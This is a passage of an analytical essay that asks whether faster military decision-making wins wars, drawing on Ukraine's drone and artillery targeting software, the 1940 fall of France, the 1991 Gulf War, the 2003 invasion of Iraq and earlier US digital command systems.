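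The best-known figure for Delta comes from *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front. A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that it once took at least 20 minutes to fire the first artillery rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and that it now takes three to five. For GIS Arta, *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* (The Asia Business Daily) reports a fall from 20 minutes to one or two, and the magazine article *Ukraine Conflict* reports that some response times fell to under a minute. On the Russian side, a 2022 RUSI study summarised by The Economist found that units with their own drones struck within three to five minutes of detecting a target, while units that had to borrow drones from a higher headquarters took about half an hour and were less accurate.

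| Force | Slower time | Faster time | Where the clock starts and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, GIS Arta (The Asia Business Daily) | 20 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes | Receiving a location to starting the attack |
| Ukraine, GIS Arta (*Ukraine Conflict*) | 20 minutes | Under 1 minute | Response to a request for fire |
| Ukraine, Delta (Méheut and Konovalova) | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | A unit's report to the first rounds |
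| Russia, without and with own drones (The Economist) | About 30 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | Detection to strike |
| Russia, targeting cycles (RUSI) | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | The whole targeting cycle |

These response times don't all measure the same thing. Cranny-Evans points out that a 155-millimetre shell takes 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, so a response of under a minute can't include the flight of a shell fired at long range. The gains reported for GIS Arta and Delta can't be added together, because both start from the same 20 minutes, and a unit that had already cut its response to a minute or two with GIS Arta would have had little left for Delta to save. The Delta figure rests on one officer's account of his own unit.

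Still, a fall from 20 minutes to about four is plausible and large. If the guns got no faster, Amdahl's formula implies that roughly 16 or more of the old 20 minutes went on reports, radio calls and decisions. That fits what Yaroslav Honchar, one of the volunteers who started Delta, told the Times reporters. He said information used to reach the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often vanished.

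In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how passing reports along by hand slows an American brigade. A drone crew may report a position by voice or chat, and soldiers then retype it into one program for the command post and another for the guns. Each handoff adds delay. With Ukraine's Delta system, software flags a probable vehicle in the video, a person identifies it and publishes it to a shared map, and everyone with permission sees the same record. One crew can keep watching the vehicle while another checks whether it has a weapon in range.

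People still approve strikes after this change. According to Andreasen, a person classifies the target, and the commander responsible for the area can engage it without asking a distant headquarters. Systems that find, choose and attack a target by themselves remain uncommon. The Ukrainians gained most of their speed by removing clerical work and delegating authority to officers nearer the front. Boyd's idea of subordinates who act without detailed orders fits the delegation rather well, but it offers little support for the claim that human approval is what slows strikes down.

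### Why slow gunners advanced in 2022

Russia entered the war with a theory of fast targeting, which Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, trace to Soviet planners of the 1980s who wanted to link reconnaissance to long-range weapons in real time. In 2014 and 2015, Russian units fighting in the Donbas around Debaltseve and Donetsk airport routinely struck Ukrainian forces within minutes of finding them. These Russian units were small and fought over a small area that their drones could saturate.

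The method broke down when Russia tried it on the scale of a country. After failing to seize Kyiv, the Russians went back to relying on massed artillery. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe uneven targeting times in the spring of 2022. Russian shells hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still orienting itself, but other soldiers recalled almost three hours passing between detection and fire. One journalist recalled seeing a battery fire 480 rockets at one position. Ukrainian soldiers estimated that for every round they fired, 10 to 20 came back, and by June Russian artillery was killing up to 100 of them a day.

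The Russians slowed down when their supply got worse. From the middle of 2022 Ukraine used long-range American rockets to hit ammunition depots, and the Russians had to disperse what was left, which reduced their rate of fire. Because depots don't move, these strikes depended on good intelligence and range far more than on quick approval. Ukrainian units also spread out and no longer presented targets worth a barrage.

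Ukrainian gunners also gained something from speed in this period. In places Russian guns outnumbered theirs 20 to one, according to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia*. GIS Arta let a Ukrainian crew set up, fire and leave within minutes. RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds found that Russian fire against enemy guns usually took 30 minutes to arrive unless drones were helping, 19FortyFive reported. A crew that leaves within ten minutes survives a 30-minute response but may well die in a three-minute one. A few minutes decided whether crews lived, and that time mattered more to the outnumbered Ukrainians.

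### The offensive that stalled

By the summer of 2023 Ukraine had digital targeting, Western guns that outranged many Russian ones, and precise rockets. Brigadier General Serhii Baranov, the head of its artillery, said in October that his crews found enemy guns and destroyed them before they were ready to fire. Yet the offensive meant to reach the town of Tokmak got only as far as the village of Robotyne.

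Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe how mines and Russian fire stopped the Ukrainian advance. Mines immobilised the leading vehicles, so Russian crews could take their time hitting them with artillery, guided bombs and the Lancet, a small drone that circles and dives on its target. Attack helicopters fired missiles from up to nine kilometres away, and Ukrainian units that had moved beyond the cover of their own air defences could do little about them. LostArmour, a pro-Russian database of strikes, lists 23 Lancet attacks in January and 134 in August.

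Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues more generally in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) and a later essay in *Foreign Affairs* that deep defences with mines, dug-in troops and reserves behind them have stopped attackers for a century. Ukraine broke through a thinly held line near Kharkiv in September 2022, but faced a deep defence a year later. The weapons on both sides had changed much less than the defence. Biddle puts most weight on force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, including cover, dispersal and combined arms, rather than on what it owns.

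In *Perseverance and Adaptation* (2023), Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, analysts who followed Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive closely, stressed that Ukraine had sent new brigades with little training into dense minefields, and that these brigades struggled to coordinate attacks by more than a few dozen soldiers and vehicles at a time. Kofman and colleagues later argued that Ukraine's prospects depended on recruiting and training infantry, building fortifications and securing ammunition. Approving strikes in one minute instead of five would do little about any of these problems.

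The fighting north of Kharkiv in May 2024 supports Kofman's argument. Western intelligence agencies had warned for months that Russia was massing troops there, so Ukraine had ample time to decide how to respond. But it was short of soldiers and held the border lightly. The Russians crossed on 10 May and quickly advanced about six kilometres.

### Who gets the credit for the standstill

Biddle and Kofman wrote most of this before drones came to dominate the battlefield. Drones inflicted under 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French study reported in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes a kill zone reaching 15 to 25 kilometres from the front, where any soldier or vehicle is at high risk of attack.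 Biddle had called the new weapons an evolution, but the roughly eightfold rise in their share of casualties makes that description somewhat harder to defend.

Ukrainian officials and their admirers credit software with making the country's drones useful. Colonel Artem Martynenko, who oversees Delta's development, calls it the "nervous system" of the drone force that has brought Russian advances to a near standstill. Méheut and Konovalova watched the system being used against a single Russian soldier running along a tree line. An officer logged the soldier's position, three drones took off within minutes, and when the first missed, the officer sent the video to two other units so they could try. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told them: "The faster your kill chain, the more likely you're to win." Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Defence Ministry's AI centre,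 said the side that decides faster will have the advantage.

Tsvok's centre makes the software and Honchar helped to found Delta, so both have reasons to praise it, but part of their case has independent support. Andreasen reports that a Ukrainian platoon-sized team stopped a whole US armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany, because the Americans saw pieces of the fight and could not pass them on quickly enough. Exercises leave out a good deal, above all whether the drones would keep arriving for weeks, but slow handoffs of information are a good explanation for such a lopsided result.

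The amount of land that changed hands also fits their account. In the war's fourth year Russia took between 4,300 and 4,800 square kilometres, according to OSW (2026), a Polish state research centre, which is under 1% of Ukraine. Its forces made local gains but could not expand them, and a much smaller Ukrainian army held a 1,200-kilometre front against them. Without fast targeting, Ukraine might well have lost more land, and perhaps the war.

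Russia also struck targets within minutes of detecting them, at least in its better units, and by 2024 it was combining drones, glide bombs and artillery in layers. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that it still struggles to turn this into decisive breakthroughs. According to a summary by Re: Russia, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhnyi, attributed the stalemate to drones' control of the low airspace. Both sides can quickly detect and strike any troops that gather to attack, in the rear as well as at the front, so neither can manoeuvre, breakthroughs fail, and armies can't exploit even accidental ones.

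Troops who break through still need supplies. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), which draws on field visits, describes attackers advancing faster than they can be supplied and losing momentum, which gives the defenders time to recover. The Germans had this problem in 1941 after advancing hundreds of kilometres, which wore out their lorries. In Ukraine it may arise within the first 20 kilometres, because drones attack the lorries.

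Fast targeting has probably helped Ukraine to survive, but nobody yet knows how much it has contributed compared with the drones themselves, the minefields and the infantry in the trenches. Armies should also be careful about applying this lesson to other wars. *Lessons That Transfer* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, calls the war the best available case for European armies but warns that it isn't necessarily the only template. Quick decisions might matter more or less in a war at sea, or in one where one side controls the air.

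### Adapting in weeks

Many who doubt the value of deciding on a strike in seconds think that changing a weapon within weeks matters a great deal. A Ukrainian soldier told reporters that hundreds of Russian drone operators arrived near Pokrovsk in 2024 with a radio frequency that the local jammers couldn't block. Several villages fell before the Ukrainians adjusted, and they would have fallen even if a commander had approved every strike instantly.

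Suppose a brigade launches 300 drones a day and 40% of them, or 120, hit their targets. The enemy then changes its jamming, and the hit rate drops to 10%, or 30 a day. Doubling the speed of decisions adds no hits, because the brigade still has only 300 drones a day. If engineers restore the 40% rate in two weeks instead of eight, the brigade gets 90 more hits a day for six weeks, or nearly 3,800 in total.

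*The Quick and the Dead*, a report by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute in Washington, argues that the main source of military advantage is the speed at which a force adapts. The force collects data in combat, changes its software, signals or tactics, and gets the change to all its units before the enemy reacts. The report states explicitly that this advantage doesn't depend on faster decisions within a fight. Its best example is Ukraine's sea drones, which drove Russia's Black Sea Fleet from open water as their makers altered hulls, payloads and steering after each engagement. Apart from the report's own modelling, much of the evidence for its general claim that the faster adapter can beat superior firepower comes from these drones, and one campaign against one navy isn't enough to establish it.

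Russia has adapted quickly too. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes engineers at ZALA, the maker of the Lancet, responding within weeks when operators complained of short range, weak warheads or poor communications. By October 2023, according to a Ukrainian spokesperson, the drone could reach 70 to 100 kilometres, against about 40 for earlier versions. Ukrainian gunners answered with nets, shelters and separate hiding places for storing and firing their guns. Ruzic cites a Russian claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets. That figure deserves caution, since one Ukrainian officer told RUSI that he had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times and that it was still working.

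Amdahl's formula also applies to adaptation. If engineers spend two days rewriting software and the army takes three months to approve, fund and distribute it, a tool that writes the code in an hour saves less than two days out of three months. Clark and his colleagues warn that, without better arrangements, AI would only speed up thinking and leave the same bottlenecks in place. The bottlenecks they list for the United States are organisational: those who fight are separated from those who buy equipment, rules separate operations from intelligence, and budgets follow predicted needs instead of current ones.

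An army can also lose this kind of lead. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit that develops its own tactics, hunted Ukrainian drone crews so well that it reportedly destroyed 70% of the drone units in one brigade. Ukraine began targeting Rubicon's operators by August 2025 and had greatly weakened the unit by early 2026, according to ISW. Russia then tried to expand Rubicon quickly, which ISW's analysts think is probably lowering the quality of its training.

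## Did speed win the campaigns credited to it?

Advocates of speed rest much of their case on three short campaigns: the German defeat of France in 1940, the American-led expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait in 1991, and the march to Baghdad in 2003. In each, the winner moved faster than the loser expected. But the winner may also have had better troops, weapons or luck, so judging how much speed contributed means asking how much worse the same army would have done at a slower pace.

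### France, 1940

One of Boyd's examples was the German attack on France, and no other campaign gives better evidence that tempo can break an army. On 10 May 1940 one German army group advanced into the Netherlands and Belgium, and the French and British sent many of their best divisions north to meet it. A HistoryNet review of a history of the campaign compares this northern advance to a "matador's cloak". Meanwhile, most of the German tank divisions drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French guarded lightly. They reached the River Meuse on 12 May and began crossing the next day. By 20 May they had reached the Channel coast and cut off the armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

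The French had expected a river crossing to take much longer, because they thought the Germans would first have to bring up heavy artillery. General Heinz Guderian, whose tank corps attacked at Sedan, had aircraft bombard the far bank instead, and his infantry crossed in rubber boats on the afternoon of 13 May. His staff had rehearsed the attack in a war game earlier in the year, so they reused those orders with new dates and times. They were very quick on the day because they had worked out the plan weeks before.

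The historian Robert Doughty traces the slow French response to a doctrine called methodical battle. Senior commanders moved infantry, tanks and artillery forward together in planned stages, and junior officers waited for instructions. On the evening of 13 May a French corps commander gave General Lafontaine, whose division held Sedan, a fresh infantry regiment and a battalion of tanks. The Germans on his side of the river had no tanks yet. But Lafontaine waited for orders, fleeing soldiers clogged the roads, and his counterattack did not begin until about half past seven the next morning. German engineers had finished a bridge during the night, and the first German tanks arrived just in time to stop him. That afternoon another French general, Flavigny, postponed a larger counterattack and spread his tanks along about 20 kilometres of front to block the roads.

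This is close to what Boyd described. The French orders suited a situation that no longer existed. If the position at Sedan changed every four hours on average, which is a guess, the formula used earlier for a moving target gives a response that took twelve hours about a 5% chance of still fitting, and one that took three hours about 47%. Saving a few minutes on one officer's approval would hardly have changed either figure.

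The German side of the campaign is more awkward for sceptics. Guderian's superior, General Ewald von Kleist, wanted him to stop and secure his bridgehead. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, recounts a heated argument, after which Kleist allowed him another day and Guderian advanced 80 kilometres. Kleist halted him again on 17 May, and Guderian offered to resign before getting permission to continue with a "reconnaissance in force". If he had followed the spirit of his orders, the French would have gained time. Needing approval from above did slow the Germans, and Guderian achieved more by stretching his authority than he would have by doing what his superiors wanted. But he was a corps commander who had spent months on the plan, and he could see for himself that the troops in front of him were collapsing.

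The Germans had a good deal of luck before any of this. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying plans for an attack through Belgium came down on Belgian soil, which helped to push the Germans towards the Ardennes and gave the Allies another reason to expect the attack further north. When the attack came, German columns jammed the forest roads for days. Allied pilots saw some of them, but French commanders discounted the reports. At Sedan, French guns destroyed most of the boats of one of Guderian's three divisions, but a sergeant called Rubarth got across with about a dozen men and knocked out the bunkers holding up the division. French artillerymen fled that evening because they had heard that German tanks were behind them, although no German tank had yet crossed the river.

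The Allied deployment probably mattered more than any of these accidents. The French high command had sent its Seventh Army, which could have served as a reserve, towards the Dutch town of Breda. When Winston Churchill flew to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was, General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, told him there was none. A faster headquarters could have used Lafontaine's and Flavigny's troops better, but it would then have had few others to send.

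Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German military historian, is the best-known critic of the idea that Germany had discovered a formula for quick victory. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, he argues that the outcome depended on how the two sides carried out their plans, including improvised ones, amid friction and the fog of war. He says Allied leaders had good reason to be confident on the eve of the 1940 attack, while many German generals feared disaster. He does not deny that speed mattered. His definition of blitzkrieg, as translated in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design*, has tanks and aircraft using "surprise and speed to confuse the enemy" before encircling him. Richardson's *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, a US Army monograph, likewise finds no major breakthrough in the art of planning campaigns.

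Tempo still best explains why a river crossing at Sedan became a breakthrough. The breakthrough led to France's defeat largely because the Allies had their best troops in the wrong place. The Germans also gambled by letting their tanks run far ahead of the infantry with open flanks. A year later, many of the same commanders tried the same methods against the Soviet Union and failed.

### The Gulf, 1991

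Iraq had far less chance of winning in 1991 than France had in 1940. After nearly six weeks of bombing, Coalition ground forces attacked the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait on 24 February, and the fighting stopped four days later. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asks why the Coalition lost so few people. About 795,000 Coalition troops took part and 240 died in the fighting, fewer than one in 3,000. The Israelis' loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times as high, and the Germans' in Poland and France more than twenty times. The best published prewar forecast predicted three times the actual Coalition losses, and most predicted more than ten times.

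Early in the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft crippled much of the Iraqi command network. Two corps moved secretly into the western desert and swung round the Iraqi flank. Many planners concluded that information and precise strikes would decide future wars. In their view, Iraq's generals lost because they could not see what was happening or respond in time.

Biddle found that the ground fighting did not fit this account. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back, together with 600 other armoured vehicles. After the ground war had begun, Iraqi headquarters also put a blocking force of roughly five divisions in the path of the main American attack. So Iraqi commanders made an important decision in time, and their troops faced the right way. The Americans attacked these troops head-on and still lost hardly anyone.

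His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February an American cavalry regiment was advancing through a sandstorm with orders to find the main Iraqi position and pin the defenders there until heavier units arrived. Captain H.R. McMaster's troop of 9 M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles reached the position at about four in the afternoon and attacked at once. In about 40 minutes they hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the regiment had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire. One M1 crew made three kills with three shots in under ten seconds.

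That supports the case for quick crews and for captains who can attack without asking. But the Iraqis made it much easier. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions from thousands of metres away and gave no protection. They laid almost no mines. Their forward observation posts sent no warning, although a single word by radio would have been enough, and the Iraqis had not arranged to treat silence from the posts as an alarm. Many crews were therefore out of their vehicles when the Americans opened fire. Some apparently thought it was another air raid and ran for the shelters.

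A defender of Boyd could fairly call this a failure of orientation, because after weeks of bombing the Iraqis had come to expect every attack from the air. But a faster Iraqi headquarters would not have fixed it, because nobody sent the crews the warning they needed.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

Researchers had recorded the movements of almost every vehicle at 73 Easting, so analysts could rerun the battle in a simulation and change one thing at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. These are the results that Biddle reports:

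| What differs from the real battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqi tanks dug in properly, still no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned, tanks still behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Iraqis warned and dug in properly | Almost 50 |
| US has no thermal sights | 16 |
| US has no thermal sights, Iraqis warned | 39 |
| US has neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| US troops arrive strung out | More than 25 |

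Thermal sights detect heat, so American gunners could see through the sandstorm and Iraqi gunners could not. If the Iraqis correct one error, the Americans lose at most three more vehicles. If they correct both, the Americans lose nearly 50, although adding the two separate effects would give only about three more. The difference arises because either mistake alone leaves the defender vulnerable to American technology. Digging in hides the tanks from the thermal sights until the range is short, and a warning gets the crews back into the tanks. Biddle concludes that skill and technology multiply each other, so advanced weapons are devastating against an enemy who makes mistakes but much less effective against one who makes few.

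Evidence from outside the simulation supports the same conclusion. The US Marines attacked in 1960s tanks without thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with M1s regularly lost mock battles to a very skilled resident force playing a T-72 army.

None of the simulated cases changed how long anyone took to decide, so they do not directly test decision speed. The warning matters because it gives crews time, but minutes of notice were enough. Biddle's list of weapons that exploit mistakes does include attack helicopters that arrive within minutes of a radio call. By the same reasoning, a faster kill chain should help most against an enemy who leaves his tanks in the open and least against one who hides them well.

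### What the critics said

Four analysts answered in the journal *International Security* in 1997. Biddle replied there and, at greater length, in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), the main source for this account of the exchange.

Daryl Press, a political scientist, thought that either better skill or better technology would have been enough. For skill, he pointed to the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle answered that the Marines were defending, or hitting Iraqis on the move, which is far easier than attacking prepared positions. For technology, Press cited Wadi al-Batin, where he argued that Iraqi tanks firing at close range could not penetrate the M1's armour. By Biddle's count, at least 76 T-72s scored between 4 and 11 hits there but still knocked out four M1s. He took this as proof that the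 Iraqis shot badly, not that the M1 was invulnerable.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the Coalition won so easily, and Biddle asked why it lost so few people. The machine-speed premise is about winning, so Press's answer weakens it more than Biddle's does. If either training or equipment alone would have been enough to win, faster decisions made little difference to the outcome.

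Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power and called 73 Easting untypical because the Iraqis seldom massed like that. Biddle replied that the blocking force had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles along more than 80 kilometres, that only about 100 of them were at 73 Easting, and that the other engagements went much the same way. Press (2001) later disagreed with Keaney too, finding in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary".

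Mahnken and Watts (1997), in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us about the Future*, gave the explanation closest to Boyd's. They credited the Coalition's situation awareness (knowledge of where everyone was and what they were doing) and the friction that the Iraqis suffered without it. They wrote that air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" some fifty divisions. Biddle objected that the Iraqis had still moved five divisions into the right place. He also noted that both of Mahnken and Watts's examples, Burqan and the town of Khafji, began with the Iraqis surprising the Coalition, which won anyway. The Iraqis had fought just as clumsily against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced hardly any threat from the air.

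Biddle's reply is convincing about the blocking force, but less so about the rest of the Iraqi army, much of which surrendered without a fight after weeks of bombing. He accepted that seeing the battlefield accurately probably matters, but complained that Mahnken and Watts had given no way to test how much it matters. Watts later argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* that the Gulf War showed that friction persists whatever the technology.

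### Baghdad, 2003

Twelve years later a smaller force went much further. American and British troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, American armour drove into the centre of Baghdad on 7 April, and the city fell on 9 April. Fewer than 200 Coalition troops had died by the end of April. General Richard Myers, the most senior American officer, called it "a new American way of war". In *Twenty-First Century Intelligence*, the historian John Ferris warned against drawing general lessons from one event, especially when military politics was involved.

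The Ashbrook Center's *A Review of The Iraq War* describes a networked force with "compressed operational cycles" that aimed to paralyse the regime by striking its pillars all at once, and that relied on its speed to protect its flanks. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, credited speed in his memoirs, and the US Army's history of the campaign, *On Point*, took a similar view. On this account, the columns arrived before the Iraqis could fall back into Baghdad and fight street by street, and their pace also broke the Iraqis' will and saved the bridges and oil wells from demolition.

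Biddle, then at the US Army War College, and his team tested these claims using 176 interviews with participants from both sides, many of them held within weeks of the fighting. He concluded that Iraqi weaknesses as well as American strengths may have been necessary for a victory with so few losses.

Many Iraqi regular soldiers had given up before the Coalition's speed could affect them. In one battalion of 520 men, 90 deserted before the air war began, and 150 were left when the commander surrendered. In a brigade near Najaf, 280 of 400 men had left before they met any American troops. Speed may even have made some Iraqi soldiers more willing to fight. On 23 March an American maintenance company got lost and drove into an ambush at Nasiriyah, and Biddle thinks the hurried pace may have contributed. Some Marine officers believed the ambush's success persuaded Iraqi troops there to stay and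 fight.

The pace did not keep defenders out of the cities either. The Iraqis moved parts of four Republican Guard divisions across the American route after the war had started, and paramilitaries were waiting in Baghdad. In two armoured raids known as "thunder runs", an American brigade killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 of them. In mock street fighting at a California air base, Marines had suffered about 100 casualties to defeat 160 defenders. At that rate the raids would have caused 600 to 1,250 American casualties, but the real figure was far lower. Biddle argues that this was because the paramilitaries shot badly and charged tanks in the open. The better-trained Republican Guard stayed outside the city, where it had worse cover, apparently because Saddam Hussein did not trust it inside.

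The battle outside Baghdad at what the Americans called Objective Montgomery shows that warning did little to help troops who could not use it. An Iraqi battalion with 20 T-72s was at full strength and had occupied a prepared position for a day. An American troop with 7 tanks and 6 Bradleys drove into the position and destroyed the battalion without losing a vehicle. Iraqi officers told interviewers that their men had fired very little live ammunition in training.

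Engineers can blow up a wired bridge in seconds, however fast the enemy is coming. In 1991 Iraq wired the Kuwaiti oil fields in about a month. In 2003 it mostly did not try, and captured officers said they would have refused orders to destroy the port of Umm Qasr.

This evidence has weaknesses. Prisoners have reasons to blame their leaders, and nobody can rerun the campaign against a competent Iraqi army. The officers who credit pace may be right that a slower advance would have given Saddam time to reverse his decision to keep his best troops out of the capital. But he would have had to stop seeing his own generals as a danger, and he had not done so during the months the Coalition spent assembling in Kuwait. Ashbrook Center's *Transforming Transformation* credits networks with a vast increase in the speed of command but says that training was the key to success. Lexington Institute's *Military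 Transformation Falters in Mesopotamia* counts the race to Baghdad as a mistake because the units that the columns bypassed later fed the resistance.

Speed in these arguments mostly means how fast tank columns drove, which is part of tempo. People made the decisions in all three wars, and none of these studies measures how long those decisions took.

### Biddle's general theory

Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, begins his review of Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004) with an old joke about Vietnam. In 1969, Pentagon analysts enter everything they can count about the United States and North Vietnam into a computer and ask when the United States will win. The answer is that it won in 1964. In his book, Biddle tries to identify what such counts leave out.

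His answer is force employment. Since about 1917, he argues, firepower has been so deadly that troops survive only if they use a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while artillery and machine guns keep the enemy pinned down. Defenders use deep positions and reserves like those that stopped Ukraine's 2023 offensive. New weapons have made war steadily more dangerous for armies that don't use these methods and have changed much less for those that do.

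Scouting, using cover and arranging artillery support all take time, so in this theory a commander who skips them moves faster but loses more people.

A deeper defence gives the defender more time to decide. Suppose attackers advance at one kilometre an hour, and the defender's reserve is six hours' drive away. If the defence is 15 kilometres deep, the defending general can take up to nine hours to decide, and his reserve will still arrive before the attackers break through. If it is 8 kilometres deep, he has two hours. If it is 3 kilometres deep, the reserve arrives too late even if he decides instantly. His speed settles the battle only in the 8-kilometre case, and there the gain comes from saving hours. At Sedan the French had troops close enough but used up the time.

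Biddle tested the theory by comparing battles in detail, looking for statistical patterns across many wars, and rerunning the 73 Easting simulations. For the detailed comparison he picked battles that should have gone the other way if numbers or weapons decided the outcome. In March 1918 the Germans had no great advantage in numbers or weapons, but they broke through a British front because they used the new methods and the British had put too many men too far forward. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen behind a huge air bombardment, and a deep German defence stopped them after about ten kilometres. The Gulf War was his third case.

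Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked in a 2005 review whether Biddle's theory was one of battle or of war. Biddle limits it to fairly intense fighting on land, so it explains little about blockades, bombing campaigns or whether a government will keep fighting after a lost battle. Critics can also complain that "skill" is as hard to test as a better OODA loop. Biddle has a better answer to this than Boyd's defenders do, because an observer can check before the battle whether tanks are dug in below ground level, whether there are mines in front of them and whether anybody is on watch.

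The theory is weaker on why some armies never learn these methods. Biddle suggests that the reason in Iraq was political, since a ruler who fears a coup shuffles his officers, limits their training together and discourages them from acting without orders. Such an army will use cover badly and decide slowly. The French army of 1940 also kept its junior officers waiting for orders, though for quite different reasons. Slow decisions and poor tactics often have the same cause, so when the slower side loses a campaign, it is hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

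## Why did earlier digital command systems deliver less than promised?

Since the 1960s the American military has built a series of computer systems to let commanders see more and act sooner, with much the same hopes it now has for AI. Several worked in tests but disappointed in war, though at least one worked better than sceptics usually admit.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent trucks and soldiers south through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of jungle roads. By 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping them, and he asked a group of university scientists called the Jasons whether a barrier could. They proposed mines and battery-powered sensors, which they thought might be in place within about a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). McNamara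 put the cost at roughly $1 billion. The service chiefs opposed the plan, and General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, thought it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical".

Igloo White, the part that went ahead in Laos, began working in late 1967. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors. Some caught in the trees and picked up engine noise, while others stuck in the ground and picked up vibrations. A circling aircraft relayed their signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched each alarm to a place on the map. Analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction, and strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes, about as long as a Ukrainian battalion using Delta takes to fire after a report.

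The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the 1968–69 dry season, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after. Senate staff pointed out that the last figure exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks North Vietnam had. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75%, which would cut the last figure to 5,000. But that discount was arbitrary, and the Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. Nobody has published how many of the trucks the sensors found. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective aircraft against trucks, mostly found its targets with its own instruments.

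Even an exact count of the trucks stopped would not show whether Igloo White worked. According to an article on the war in Laos in Air & Space Forces Magazine, North Vietnam could sustain its operations in the South on as little as 60 tons of supplies a day, or about 30 truckloads. If 100 loaded trucks had set out each day, American aircraft would have had to stop more than 70 of them daily before the troops ran short.

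The North Vietnamese also adapted. They hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected people by smell, drove animals up the trail, and built a mile or two of new road a day, some of it in areas without sensors. In 1972 their tanks came all the way down the trail undetected. American aircraft could reach a convoy in minutes, but the North Vietnamese still chose when to fight. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, concludes that the bombing only inconvenienced the enemy. He blames the jungle, the limits of the technology, poor knowledge of the trail, and North Vietnam's resilience and control of the tempo of operations.

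The same sensors did much better at Khe Sanh, a Marine base that the North Vietnamese besieged in early 1968. The Marines had objected strongly to the barrier but found the sensors very effective there. The enemy had to come close to a place the defenders already knew, so an alarm gave the Marines most of the information they needed.

### The digitised brigade

Westmoreland came round to the idea. In 1969, as the Army's chief of staff, he predicted that the Army would be able to locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, and that an automated battlefield was no more than ten years away. The Army ran its first full trial of something similar in March 1997, as part of its Force XXI programme. It fitted one brigade's vehicles with computers linked by radio, so that each crew could see where the others were and where enemy forces had been reported. The brigade then went to the Army's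 training centre in California to fight the skilled resident force that Biddle cites.

The Army hoped that the brigade would kill more, lose less and keep up a faster tempo than an ordinary one. Government reviews found no clear gain on any of these measures. The network delivered only about three in ten of its digital messages, so crews' maps often left out much of the battle. But the test was weak evidence for or against the system, because it involved one brigade, a few mock battles, and prototype equipment that the soldiers had barely had time to learn.

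Supporters could point to measured gains in speed. *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), a book by David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein, reported that in the Army's experiments digital tools cut the time needed to plan a division's attack from 72 hours to 12, and the time for an artillery request from three minutes to half a minute. A division gains a great deal if it gives the 60 hours saved to its battalions to scout and rehearse, but it may arrive less prepared if it attacks 60 hours sooner. Readers can't tell from the planning figures which would happen.

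### Fighters with and without a data link

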